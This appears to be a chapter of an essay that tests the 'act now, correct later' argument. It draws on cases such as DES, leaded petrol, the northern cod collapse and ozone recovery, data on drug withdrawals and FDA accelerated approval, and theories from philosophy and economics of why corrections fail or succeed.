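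## What happened when warnings came too late?

The regulator in that example limits a risky medicine to patients who have little to lose. Doctors did the opposite with diethylstilbestrol (DES), a cheap synthetic oestrogen that the British chemist Charles Dodds and colleagues first made in 1938. They gave it to millions of pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and one manufacturer recommended a version of it for "routine prophylaxis in all pregnancies".

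### A cancer that took a generation to appear

Miscarriage was a serious problem that doctors could not treat. Herbst and Anderson (2015), in *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment*, explain that doctors blamed a faulty hormonal environment, although the main causes were genetic. Doctors had noticed that oestrogen fell when a pregnancy failed, so they tried to replace it. According to Ibarreta and Swan, in *The DES story*, the fall is a result of miscarriage, not its cause.

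Researchers reported as early as 1938 that DES caused cancer in laboratory animals. In 1948 a physician who believed in the treatment warned of possible "latent" effects on the child's reproductive system. But nobody ran long-term toxicity tests, and no register tracked the children's later illnesses.

DES also had no benefit to weigh against its risk. In 1953 William Dieckmann and colleagues published a trial that compared DES with a placebo and found no significant difference in pregnancy outcomes. In 1978 other researchers reanalysed the figures, using methods that had been available in 1953, and found that DES had increased the risk of the outcomes it was meant to prevent. Doctors kept prescribing the drug for nearly 20 years after the trial.

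The first sign of harm in people came in 1970, when doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital reported a rare vaginal cancer in seven young women. A year later Arthur Herbst and colleagues compared eight patients with 32 women who did not have the cancer, four for each patient. Seven of the patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, and none of the other women's mothers had. So in seven of the eight groups of five, exactly one woman's mother had taken the drug. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance that this woman would be the patient in all seven groups was about 1 in 78,000.

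Seven months later the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told doctors to stop giving DES to pregnant women. The decision was quick, but it came 24 years after the drug went on the US market for use in pregnancy.

The warning could easily have come even later. The cancer struck fewer than one in 1,000 of the daughters, and the patients turned up at the same hospital because doctors there had used DES heavily since the earliest experiments. Ibarreta and Swan think that if the seven women had gone to several different hospitals, the danger might well have gone unrecognised. In that case, researchers would probably never have found the more common injuries either. Many of the daughters had malformed wombs, and they faced higher risks of miscarriage, premature birth and pregnancy outside the womb.

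Other countries reacted more slowly. The French authorities did not warn against use in pregnancy until 1977, and doctors in Mexico, Uganda and Poland were still prescribing DES to pregnant women in the early 1990s. Worldwide, the drug reached an estimated 10 million mothers, daughters and sons. Withdrawing it protected later pregnancies, and screening helped doctors find some cancers early enough to cure, but nothing could reverse the changes in daughters already born.

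The first premise of the act-and-correct argument was false here, because the harm did not appear until a generation had grown up with it. The fifth premise was false by 1953, when the trial gave doctors no reason to act.

### "Show me the data"

Nobody had promised to watch for harm from DES, but the makers of leaded petrol made a promise very close to the act-and-correct argument.

In 1921 chemists at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. Physicians had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous, and about a dozen workers soon died making the additive. But nobody knew whether the much smaller amounts of lead in exhaust fumes would harm the public.

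In May 1925, the US Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol. Robert Kehoe, a physician who worked for the additive's maker, the Ethyl Corporation, told the conference that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, the company would stop selling leaded petrol "from that moment". Until then, he said, something so useful should not be given up "on the basis of opinion". *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) argues that this put all the risk on the public. If the petrol was harmful, proving it would take a long time, and the companies could keep selling it meanwhile.

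One doctor at the conference proposed the opposite rule, that the company should withhold the petrol until someone had conclusively shown it was not poisonous. That is also too much to ask, since nobody can prove that a substance never does harm. But Kehoe could have improved his promise by specifying what would count as showing a danger and who would decide.

An expert committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. In 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that wider use and longer exposure might reveal chronic disease, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The Public Health Service never continued it. Needleman and Gee write in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors paid for every study of the additive over the next 40 years.

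Kehoe directed much of this research, which shows that decades of monitoring can still miss harm. He compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that a certain amount of lead was natural and harmless. Critics replied that everyone in the plant had breathed the fumes. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village, found lead in them too, and took this as confirmation.

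In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that typical Americans had at least 100 times as much lead in their bodies as they would have had if nobody had ever mined it. He put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre. City air contained more than 1 microgram, about 2,000 times the natural level but only about a hundredth of the roughly 100 micrograms that Kehoe had calculated was safe.

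In Gans's model of learning by doing, full adoption always reveals a harm. But the near-universal use of leaded petrol helped to hide its harm, because researchers could find almost no one with low blood lead for comparison. In the 1960s, US health officials considered a child's blood lead high only at 60 micrograms per decilitre. Once levels fell, researchers could study children with far less lead and found effects on IQ below 10 micrograms.

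In 1973, the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages. By then General Motors also wanted lead removed, because it ruined the catalytic converters the company planned to fit to new cars. The Ethyl Corporation went to court to block the order instead of stopping sales "from that moment", and lost in 1976. Over the next four years, refiners halved the amount of lead they used, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent.

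That fall shows that correction worked, but it began about 50 years after the conference. Americans burned more than 6 million tons of lead in petrol between 1926 and 1985, and much of it is still in soil and dust. The damage to children's brains is mostly permanent. Leaded petrol for cars was still sold somewhere in the world until 2021.

The second premise failed for four decades because the people who held most of the data treated ordinary exposure as normal and therefore harmless. The third failed when independent scientists recognised the danger and the company fought the remedy. The fifth was doubtful from the start. Needleman and Gee report that engineers already knew that alcohol prevented knocking, though it cost more, and that the Surgeon General had planned to spend days of the conference on alternatives. The conference lasted less than seven hours, and no industry speaker mentioned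 them.

### How northern cod collapsed under observation

Unlike leaded petrol, Canada's northern cod had regular monitoring by government scientists, and everyone knew that overfishing was possible. Catches off Newfoundland and Labrador peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, and the stock then shrank for a decade. After Canada took control of most of these waters in 1977, it set a quota each year, so officials expected to correct any mistake at the next assessment.

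Scientists estimated the cod stock partly from how much fish trawlers caught per hour, and this measure misled them. If cod fill 100 fishing grounds and half of the grounds then empty, skippers will move to the other 50 and catch as much per hour as before. The catch rate will look healthy although half the fish have gone. Carl Walters and Jean-Jacques Maguire, in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse* (1996), warn that using commercial catch rates to track a stock carries a major risk of overestimating it.

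Other evidence came from inshore fishers, who used fixed traps and nets, which catch only fish that come to them. They complained of poor catches from the mid-1980s, but the official assessments remained more optimistic. When scientists sharply reduced their estimates in 1989, the government cut the quota by much less than they advised. It closed the fishery in July 1992.

The closure could stop the fishing but not other causes of death, and the stock went on shrinking until 1995. The Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that at the peak, around 1992 to 1994, more than 90 per cent of older cod were dying each year from causes other than fishing, up from less than a third earlier. The water was extremely cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991.

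The second premise failed first, since officials had the measurements but did not recognise what was happening. The fourth then failed for 32 years, until the ban on commercial fishing ended in 2024.

The stock is now much healthier. At the start of 2026 it contained about 542,000 tonnes of spawning fish, and the Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat puts the chance that it is in the official "Healthy Zone" at 70 per cent. But scientists have also lowered the stock size that counts as healthy, so according to the assessment, the stock's status has improved by more than the increase in fish alone would justify.

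In June 2026 the government raised the commercial quota to 59,000 tonnes. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group that had asked for no increase, reports that the total catch from all fishing is expected to rise by about 55 per cent, which would bring it to roughly 66,000 tonnes. For a slightly smaller catch of about 64,000 tonnes a year, the official assessment gives a 44 per cent chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than it is now. The chance would be 36 per cent if the catch stayed the same and 21 per cent if all fishing stopped.

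The new quota therefore depends on officials noticing any decline in time, and their data have gaps. The 2025 survey was incomplete, and nobody directly measures the recreational catch. Scientists have also set aside the results from fish tagged since 2020 because those results conflict with the surveys, and the scientists do not yet know why.

### The ozone layer, forty years after the hole

Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist behind leaded petrol, also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). They seemed ideal for refrigerators and spray cans because they are not flammable or toxic. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

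Scientists were already measuring ozone, and after they found the Antarctic hole in 1985, governments acted quickly. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that has since almost eliminated production of the chemicals that deplete ozone.

The first three premises therefore held reasonably well, and the correction is among the most successful on record. But much of the harm has lasted for decades because CFCs break down slowly. The amount of ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica peaked only around 2000. According to the WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, it has since fallen by about a third relative to the level before the hole appeared.

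The international assessment of 2022 projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Governments agreed on a treaty two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, but Antarctic ozone will take about 79 years from the treaty to recover. Most of the delay comes from the atmosphere's slow response, which governments cannot speed up. The recovery will not undo the skin cancers that the extra ultraviolet light causes in the meantime.

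Weather can hide the trend in any one year. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, reports that after a small ozone hole in 2025, the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. An unusually powerful ring of winds around Antarctica caused it, and the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels. NOAA still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. Scientists need long, unbroken records to confirm this, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the WMO's warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing.

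### Were these cases chosen because they failed?

A defender of acting now could fairly object that historians write about disasters, and seldom about a product that did no harm or a fault that somebody fixed within a month. The accounts of DES by Ibarreta and Swan and of lead by Needleman and Gee both come from *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a European series that set out to collect failures like these. The four failures prove that the premises can fail and show how, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

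A better sample would include every case of a given kind, not just the notorious ones. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records and the medical literature for all prescription medicines that regulators or companies withdrew because of suspected harm. They found 462, nearly all withdrawn between 1953 and 2013, and measured how long each stage took. The table gives the medians, with the range for the middle half of the medicines in brackets.

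| Stage | All 462 medicines | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of the harm | 8 years (2–20) | 4 years (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years (1–15) | 3 years (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6–34) | 10 years (3–19) |

(The medians for the two stages do not add up to the median for the whole, because different medicines lie in the middle of each list.)

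So long lags are not limited to famous disasters. Medicines whose first reports came quickly did not leave the market any sooner after those reports. Companies or regulators withdrew 179 of the medicines in just one country, and only 43 worldwide.

Regulators usually acted without requiring the kind of proof that Kehoe demanded. For 71 per cent of the medicines, the best evidence before withdrawal was reports about individual patients. Some of those withdrawals may have been mistakes, which is a risk of acting on weak evidence.

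Lags are shorter for newer medicines, which Onakpoya and colleagues attribute partly to better reporting, but their method exaggerates the improvement. A medicine launched in 2003 could enter the sample only if it was withdrawn within about ten years, while one launched in 1963 had fifty. The sample therefore omits newer medicines whose slow harms nobody has detected yet.

The sample has a larger gap of the same kind, because it includes only medicines that regulators withdrew and leaves out harmful ones that are still on sale. Suppose regulators missed one harmful medicine for every two they withdrew. Three quarters of the withdrawn medicines left the market within 34 years, but those would be only half of all the harmful ones, so the median lag would be 34 years instead of 18.

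The review also omits harms that regulators dealt with by adding a warning or restricting use, some of which they may have handled quickly. It excludes herbal and non-prescription products, and it has no figures for how many patients were harmed. Onakpoya and colleagues could not measure the time between the first injury and the first published report, though they doubt it was long.

The low rate of withdrawals does favour the defender. Onakpoya and colleagues cite estimates that regulators later withdrew fewer than 2 per cent of the new medicines the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011, and about 3 per cent of those approved in the United States and Canada between 1992 and 2011. But a low rate can mean either that most medicines were safe or that poor monitoring missed the harm. African countries withdrew the fewest medicines, and only 4 per cent of those countries had even a moderately developed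 system for tracking side effects.

The low rate also reflects the testing that modern medicines undergo before sale, so it would be a poor guide to the risk of an untested step, such as putting lead in petrol in 1923.

### Two cases in which adjustment worked

The Montreal Protocol is an example of acting early and correcting later. When governments signed it, scientists had not yet settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The first version only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, which would not have been enough. But it also required regular reviews of the science, and as the evidence grew stronger, governments agreed in 1990 to end production and in 1992 to end it sooner. Scientific American's *The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts* credits the treaty with several rounds of successful amendments. Many manufacturers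 replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

A mistaken treaty would have been much easier to correct later than continued CFC emissions. If CFCs had turned out to be harmless, factories could have started making them again, and the main loss would have been money. If governments had waited for certainty, the chlorine from CFCs released in the meantime would have stayed in the atmosphere for decades.

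Correction can also make a dangerous product worth using. Clozapine treats schizophrenia but sometimes destroys white blood cells. Its maker withdrew it in several countries in the 1970s after deaths in Finland. Later trials showed that it helped patients for whom other medicines had failed, and in 1989 the FDA approved it on condition that patients had regular blood tests. Pharmacists could supply more tablets only if the latest test was satisfactory.

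Gilbert Honigfeld and colleagues reported in *Reducing Clozapine-Related Morbidity and Mortality* (1998) that, of 99,502 American patients who took the drug in the first five years, 382 developed the blood disorder and 12 died. Earlier experience had suggested that about 150 would die. Later correction worked because a simple test could detect the harm early, a doctor could stop the drug the same day, and the white cells usually grew back. The patients also had few alternatives, so waiting would have left many of them seriously ill.

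## Will those who promised to correct do it?

Patients on clozapine could not get more tablets without a blood test, so the safeguard did not depend on anyone's resolve. Most promises of correction do. They require an official, years later, to stop something that people have come to depend on, and that official may have private reasons not to. One company promised in 1925 to stop selling leaded petrol, but went to court when the order came.

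### Does a correction count if nobody will make it?

Philosophers have debated this question since the 1970s, usually through the case of Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith devised it, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it famous in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper for an upcoming job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the comments, the student gets a first-rate job. If the professor declines, the student asks someone less able and gets a second-rate job. If the professor agrees but writes nothing, the student gets no job. The professor could write the comments after agreeing, but would not. Should the professor agree?

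Possibilists think a person should agree, because people ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts they could perform over their lives, and that series starts with agreeing. Actualists think the person should not agree, because they judge an act by what would actually follow from it.

A ministry deciding on a new pesticide can be in the same position. Its best option would be to approve the pesticide, watch for harm and ban it at the first sign of trouble. Refusing would be second best, and approving without watching would be worst. If the ministry would not keep watch, a possibilist still counts the possibility of correction in favour of approving, while an actualist gives it no weight.

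The main objection to possibilism is that following it can bring about the worst outcome. It implies that the professor ought to agree to write the comments, however terrible the result of not writing them would be. Christopher Woodard adds a case about self-interest, in which Smith is afraid of flying and would not board the plane even after buying a ticket. It is hard to believe that Smith should buy the ticket. Possibilists reply that the professor has an unconditional duty to agree and write the comments, but also a conditional duty to decline, given that the comments will never come. For the act-and-correct argument, this is a large concession, because people who doubt a ministry's promise to correct are asking what the ministry should do given how it will behave.

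Actualism seems to excuse people too easily. The professor escapes a duty by being lazy, and a ministry that neglects its inspectors could use that neglect as an excuse for denying farmers a useful product. In a more extreme case, it implies that a murderer ought to kill one person today if he will otherwise kill ten tomorrow, even though he could kill nobody.

Jackson and Pargetter accept part of both answers. In a passage that *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes, they separate how to value an option from which options to compare. On their view, the professor ought to agree and write the comments, but it does not follow that the professor ought to agree. In the same way, "approve and monitor" can be the right policy while "approve" is the wrong one, so a minister who describes the merits of approving and monitoring has not shown that approval alone is justified.

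The dispute matters less when the person who promises a correction is not the one who must make it. Possibilism is about what an agent can do, and a minister in office today does not control whoever holds the post in 2040. Even a possibilist minister should therefore try to predict what the successor will do. The dispute returns if we treat the government as a single agent that lives through many ministers. Outsiders can also set the dispute aside. Possibilists such as Fred Feldman and Erik Carlson hold that a friend who knows the comments will never come should advise the professor to decline. A parliament judging a ministry's plan is in the friend's position, so it should try to predict what the ministry will do.

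Smith later proposed that what matters is what people can ensure now. On this account, an agent can do something later only if wanting it now would lead to it being done. A ministry may therefore count a later correction in favor of acting now if it can bind itself today, for instance with a trigger or a bond, but not if it merely hopes to be conscientious in ten years.

### A council that licenses a smelter

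Theorists of planning draw a related distinction between naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers. Naive choosers pick the best plan and assume they will carry it out. Sophisticated choosers predict which parts of the plan they will drop and pick the best of what remains. Resolute choosers adopt the best plan and stick to it, even when dropping it has become more attractive. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

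Suppose a town council is deciding whether to license a smelter. Refusing is worth 0. If the council grants the licence, there is an even chance that the smelter turns out to be clean, which is worth 40. Otherwise, its fumes turn out to damage children's lungs, and the council must decide whether to close it. Closing it makes the whole venture worth −10, and leaving it open makes it worth −80.

But by then 300 people will work at the smelter and an election will be near, so the councillors will prefer to keep it open.

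| Council | What it expects to do if the fumes are harmful | Expected value of licensing | Decision | Real average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Close the smelter | (40 − 10)/2 = 15 | License | −20 |
| Sophisticated | Leave it open | (40 − 80)/2 = −20 | Refuse | 0 |
| Resolute | Close the smelter, and it does | (40 − 10)/2 = 15 | License | 15 |

The naive council and the resolute one make the same promise of later correction when they grant the licence, so nobody can tell which will keep it until the bad news arrives.

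Usually nobody is certain how the council will behave. If *c* is the chance that it closes a harmful smelter, licensing is worth

½ × 40 + ½ × [−10*c* − 80(1 − *c*)] = 35*c* − 20,

so the council should grant the licence only if *c* is above about 57 per cent. Under deep uncertainty, people may disagree about *c* as much as they do about the fumes.

Resolute choice has the best result in the table, but critics ask why rational people would carry out a plan when, at that moment, they prefer to drop it. McClennen answers that people who can do this fare better over their lives by their own standards. Even if that is right, it helps a council less than it helps a single person, because the councillors who made the resolution may lose their seats to successors who had no part in it.

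### Postponing the correction a year at a time

The councillors abandon their plan because their interests change. *Timing decisions under model uncertainty* (Auster and Kellner, 2023) shows that deep uncertainty can lead someone to abandon a plan even when their interests stay fixed. The paper's decision-maker wants to act as late as possible but before an unknown deadline. Several models of the situation seem plausible, and the decision-maker chooses the plan with the best worst case across all of them.

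In an invented example, a regulator has to replace the floodgates of an old dam. The replacement design gets better every year, but new gates are worth nothing if a great flood comes before they are installed. One engineer puts the chance of such a flood at 30 per cent a year and values new gates at 100 today, rising by 20 each year. Another expects no great flood and values the gates mostly for cheaper maintenance, at 60 today, rising by 5 each year. The table shows the lower of the two engineers' values for each plan.

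| Further years of waiting | Judged today | Judged a year later, if no flood | Judged two years later, if no flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| 1 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| 2 | 69 | 75 | 80 |
| 3 | 55 | 62 | 69 |

Today the regulator plans to replace the gates in two years. Each year after that, the best plan is again to wait two years. Once a year has passed safely, the first engineer's figures no longer include its risk, so waiting always looks better than acting at once, and the regulator never replaces the gates. If the first engineer is right, the chance of a great flood within five years is 83 per cent.

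Auster and Kellner find that decision-makers who foresee this problem may act earlier than they would like, to stop themselves from putting it off too long. The problem also depends on what is uncertain. If the models assign the same value to acting and differ only in how much time is left, the decision-maker acts as soon as acting is best under any one of them. In another version, the decision-maker discards models that fit events badly. This strengthens the short-term temptation to wait, because each quiet year worsens the fit of models with an early deadline.

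### Why a failing policy survives

Past spending can make it harder to stop. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played managers dividing research money between two parts of a company. Students whose own first choice had done badly gave that part about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students who inherited the same bad choice from someone else gave it about $9 million. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (*The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, 1985) asked people whether they would spend a last $1 million on an aircraft that was already worse than a rival's. When the story said the company had already spent $9 million on it, 41 of 48 people said yes. When it mentioned no earlier spending, 10 of 60 did. Both studies used imaginary decisions with nothing at stake, but Staw's result suggests that whoever approved a step is a poor choice to decide when to end it.

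Politicians may also persist with a policy because stopping it would look like admitting a mistake. In Majumdar and Mukand's *Policy Gambles*, a government cares about its reputation because it wants to win elections. The model predicts that such a government may try a new policy that both it and the voters know will probably fail. It may also prefer not to learn from experience and keep an inefficient policy going.

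A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows why a government can gain by keeping a failing policy. Suppose the policies of able governments work 80 per cent of the time and those of weak governments 40 per cent, and voters think the government is equally likely to be either. If it scraps its policy, voters learn that the policy failed and lower their estimate of the chance that the government is able to 25 per cent. If every government keeps its policy until the election, voters learn nothing from that and their estimate stays at 50 per cent. If the policy turns out to work, their estimate rises to 67 per cent, so a government heading for defeat may keep a policy that is unlikely to succeed. If this is how governments reason, corrections should be rare before elections and more common after a change of party, since a new government can scrap its predecessor's failures without embarrassment.

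Even a decision-maker with no bias and no voters to please may fail to stop a bad project. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" to describe socialist firms that overspent because they expected the state to rescue them. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin explained in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) why a sensible lender might keep funding such projects. Suppose a slow project costs 10 this year and 10 next year, and repays 14. A lender who recognised it at the start would refuse, because it loses 6 overall. But the lender cannot tell slow projects from good ones until it has spent the first 10, and by then it will fund the second year because another 10 brings back 14. The managers of slow projects know this in advance, so they apply for funding.

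Unlike Staw's students, who mistakenly put more money into a failing investment, this lender is right to make the second payment when the time comes, but it is worse off because others know it reasons this way. Dewatripont and Maskin predict that rescues will be more common when one rich lender, such as a state, holds all the money. If several smaller lenders would have to share the second payment, a rescue is less attractive and the threat to stop becomes believable. A government's warning that it will cut off a project that misses its targets is therefore least believable when the project is half built and worth finishing.

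Other people also adapt to a policy, which gives them more to lose if it ends. In Stephen Coate and Stephen Morris's *Policy Persistence* (1999), firms respond to a policy by making investments that pay off only while it lasts. Suppose a subsidy for crop-based fuel is worth 2 million to a firm that has not yet built a refinery. Once the firm has built one, losing the subsidy would cost it 30 million, so it will spend far more on lobbying to keep the subsidy than it would have spent to get it. Assuming that politicians respond to such pressure, the model predicts that a policy can survive after its purpose has gone, even if the same government would not introduce it today. A government therefore has a reason to refuse a measure that would be useful for only a few years.

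### Medicines sold on condition of later proof

Since 1992 the FDA has let companies sell some medicines for serious diseases before anyone has shown that they help patients live longer or better. Under this process, called accelerated approval, the agency relies on an early sign, such as shrinking tumours, and requires the company to run a confirming trial afterwards, which makes the promise of correction a condition of sale. Patients get the drugs about three years earlier than they otherwise would, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025).

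Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, followed 113 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA for a total of 167 uses between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 61 per cent of these uses had received regular approval, 19 per cent had been withdrawn, and 20 per cent were still awaiting a decision. Depending on those decisions, the share withdrawn will end up between 19 and 39 per cent.

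Regular approval does not always mean that patients benefit. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu et al., 2024) examined the 46 cancer drug uses that were granted accelerated approval by the FDA from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. The agency had converted 29 to regular approval, ten had been withdrawn, and seven were still undecided after a median of 6.3 years. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46, so at least nine uses gained regular approval without that evidence.

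Bad drugs can stay on sale for years. Tibau and colleagues found 31 uses that had been withdrawn. Their median time on the market was 3.8 years if the confirming trial had already begun when the FDA gave its approval, and 7.3 years if it had not. The numbers are small and the ranges overlap, but the difference is in the expected direction. Nine of the 31 uses were withdrawn because the confirming evidence never came.

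*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a study of the 102 uses that won regular approval, found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their confirming trials soonest. It concluded that patients and doctors should treat a late trial as a warning. One possible reason is that a company that expects bad results delays the trial so it can keep selling the drug. A more innocent one is that a large benefit shows up sooner in a trial than a small one.

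Withdrawals may have become faster. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), an American Association for Cancer Research report on Liu and colleagues' study, says the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for approvals in 2013 to 3.6 years for those in 2017. But part of the fall comes from the method, as in the review of 462 withdrawn medicines. The newest drugs had been on sale for only about six years when the researchers counted, so any later withdrawals were not included.

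The best-known failure of the old system was Makena, which the FDA approved in 2011 to prevent premature birth. In 2019 the confirming trial found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the company contested it, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023. Congress changed the law in December 2022. The FDA may now require a confirming trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and companies must report on their progress every six months. The changes also let the agency withdraw a drug "more quickly", according to an FDA spokesperson quoted by HealthDay (2024). The FDA has used the stricter standard to reject odronextamab, a lymphoma drug, because its confirming trial was not far enough along, according to pharmaphorum's *Study points to weaknesses in FDA accelerated approval path*.

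The lung cancer drug Zepzelca shows how the system works in 2026. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in June 2020. Six years later, on 12 June 2026, its maker announced the results of a 724-patient confirmatory trial. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports a median survival of 8.7 months with Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months with ordinary chemotherapy. The FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September, 110 days after the announcement.

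That is much faster than with Makena, but the new law may not be the reason. Zepzelca's maker agreed to the withdrawal, and it had less to lose than Makena's maker because Zepzelca is still approved for another stage of the same disease. Patients who took Zepzelca instead of chemotherapy in those six years probably didn't live any longer. They did have fewer serious side effects. In the trial, 35 per cent of patients on Zepzelca had them, compared with 64 per cent of those on chemotherapy.

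Outside the accelerated programme, the FDA often approves a drug on condition that its maker studies its safety later, and makers can fall far behind on these studies. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, a medicine for rare autoimmune diseases. In 2021 the FDA approved it against the advice of some of its own experts, who thought the safety data insufficient, and required a study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025 the company had enrolled 21. Meanwhile the FDA had identified dozens of cases in which the drug had possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the dangers the study was supposed to investigate.

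Tavneos may not be typical. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that companies completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs that had them. Most companies therefore do the work eventually, though possibly after long delays, since a study that finishes five years late still counts as complete.

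The FDA also needs people to read the results and act on them. It lost many of its staff in 2025. It still had more than a thousand vacancies in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). A legal power to withdraw drugs quickly is less useful if the office that has to use it is short of staff.

### Policies that a few votes decided

Most laws, unlike medicines, have no agency whose job is to reconsider them, and it is hard to tell whether a law has lasted because it works or because nobody looked at it again. One way to find out is to compare close votes. If one state passes a measure with 50.5 per cent of the vote and another rejects a similar one that got 49.5 per cent, the two electorates wanted nearly the same thing. Any large difference between their laws decades later must come from whether the measure passed.

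The economist Zach Freitas-Groff used this method in *Persistence in Policy* (2023) to study more than 800 state policies that American voters had passed or rejected since 1900, all in votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. A hundred years later, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed.

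If voters and legislators regularly reconsidered old decisions, the two figures, 80 and 40 per cent, should have converged. People deciding afresh would choose some single share of these policies, and the two figures must differ from that share by an average of at least 20 percentage points. So in at least about one case in five, the state has a law it would not choose today or lacks one it would. This assumes that living under a policy gives people no good reason to keep it. Sometimes it does, as when the policy was to build a canal and the state has already built it.

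Rejections were easier to correct than adoptions. Nearly 40 per cent of the rejected policies later came into force, while only a little over 20 per cent of the adopted ones disappeared. This is partly because campaigners who narrowly lose try again. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) found that towns that narrowly rejected a land conservation measure went on to hold, on average, about half a referendum more than towns that narrowly passed one. This is a point in favour of waiting rather than acting, because mistaken rejections seem to be reconsidered more often than mistaken adoptions.

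Freitas-Groff argues that policies persist because people stop paying attention to them. Policies lasted about equally long regardless of their subject or the size of their effects, but those that attracted more public interest were less persistent. He found no evidence that policies build up their own support. That counts against Coate and Morris's model as a general account, though the model may still apply to subsidies and other measures that give a few firms a great deal to lose. His results also suggest that a harmful policy can survive even if nobody defends it.

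### Do difficulties call forth solutions?

The economist Albert Hirschman thought people who commit too hastily often end up better off. In *The Principle of the Hiding Hand* (1967), he described a paper mill in what was then East Pakistan, built to use the bamboo of the nearby hills. Soon after it opened, the bamboo flowered and died. The managers brought in bamboo by river from other parts of the country and began looking for faster-growing plants. The mill ended up with a more varied and secure supply than its planners had intended.

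Hirschman argued that people underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own ingenuity, and that the first mistake makes up for the second. If planners had foreseen that the bamboo would die, they would never have built the mill, because they could not also have foreseen the solution.

Hirschman saw a benefit in what worries critics of the act-and-correct argument. The managers solved the problem because they could no longer walk away. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, being unable to walk away lets bad projects survive, whereas for Hirschman it forces people to turn them into good ones. Which happens more often is an empirical question, and Hirschman had studied only eleven projects.

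Bent Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein answered Hirschman in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2016), using data on 2,062 projects such as dams, railways and roads. On average, the projects cost more and brought fewer benefits than planners had forecast. Unexpected benefits outweighed unexpected costs, as Hirschman had described, in only about one case in five. They conclude that ignorance usually leads people to approve bad projects, and that ordinary over-optimism explains the results.

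Lavagnon Ika objected in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* (2018) that this test misrepresents Hirschman's argument, because Hirschman was writing about how people solve problems, which a comparison of forecast and actual costs does not measure. Ika reported results more favourable to Hirschman from 161 World Bank projects. Flyvbjerg replied that year that over-optimism was still the better explanation. The results also depend on when projects are measured. Studies of roads and railways often compare forecasts with traffic in the first years of operation, and a mill that needed ten years to find new bamboo would look like a failure in its second. Still, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's sample is far larger than either of the others, and someone who starts a large construction project hoping that ingenuity will rescue it will probably be disappointed.

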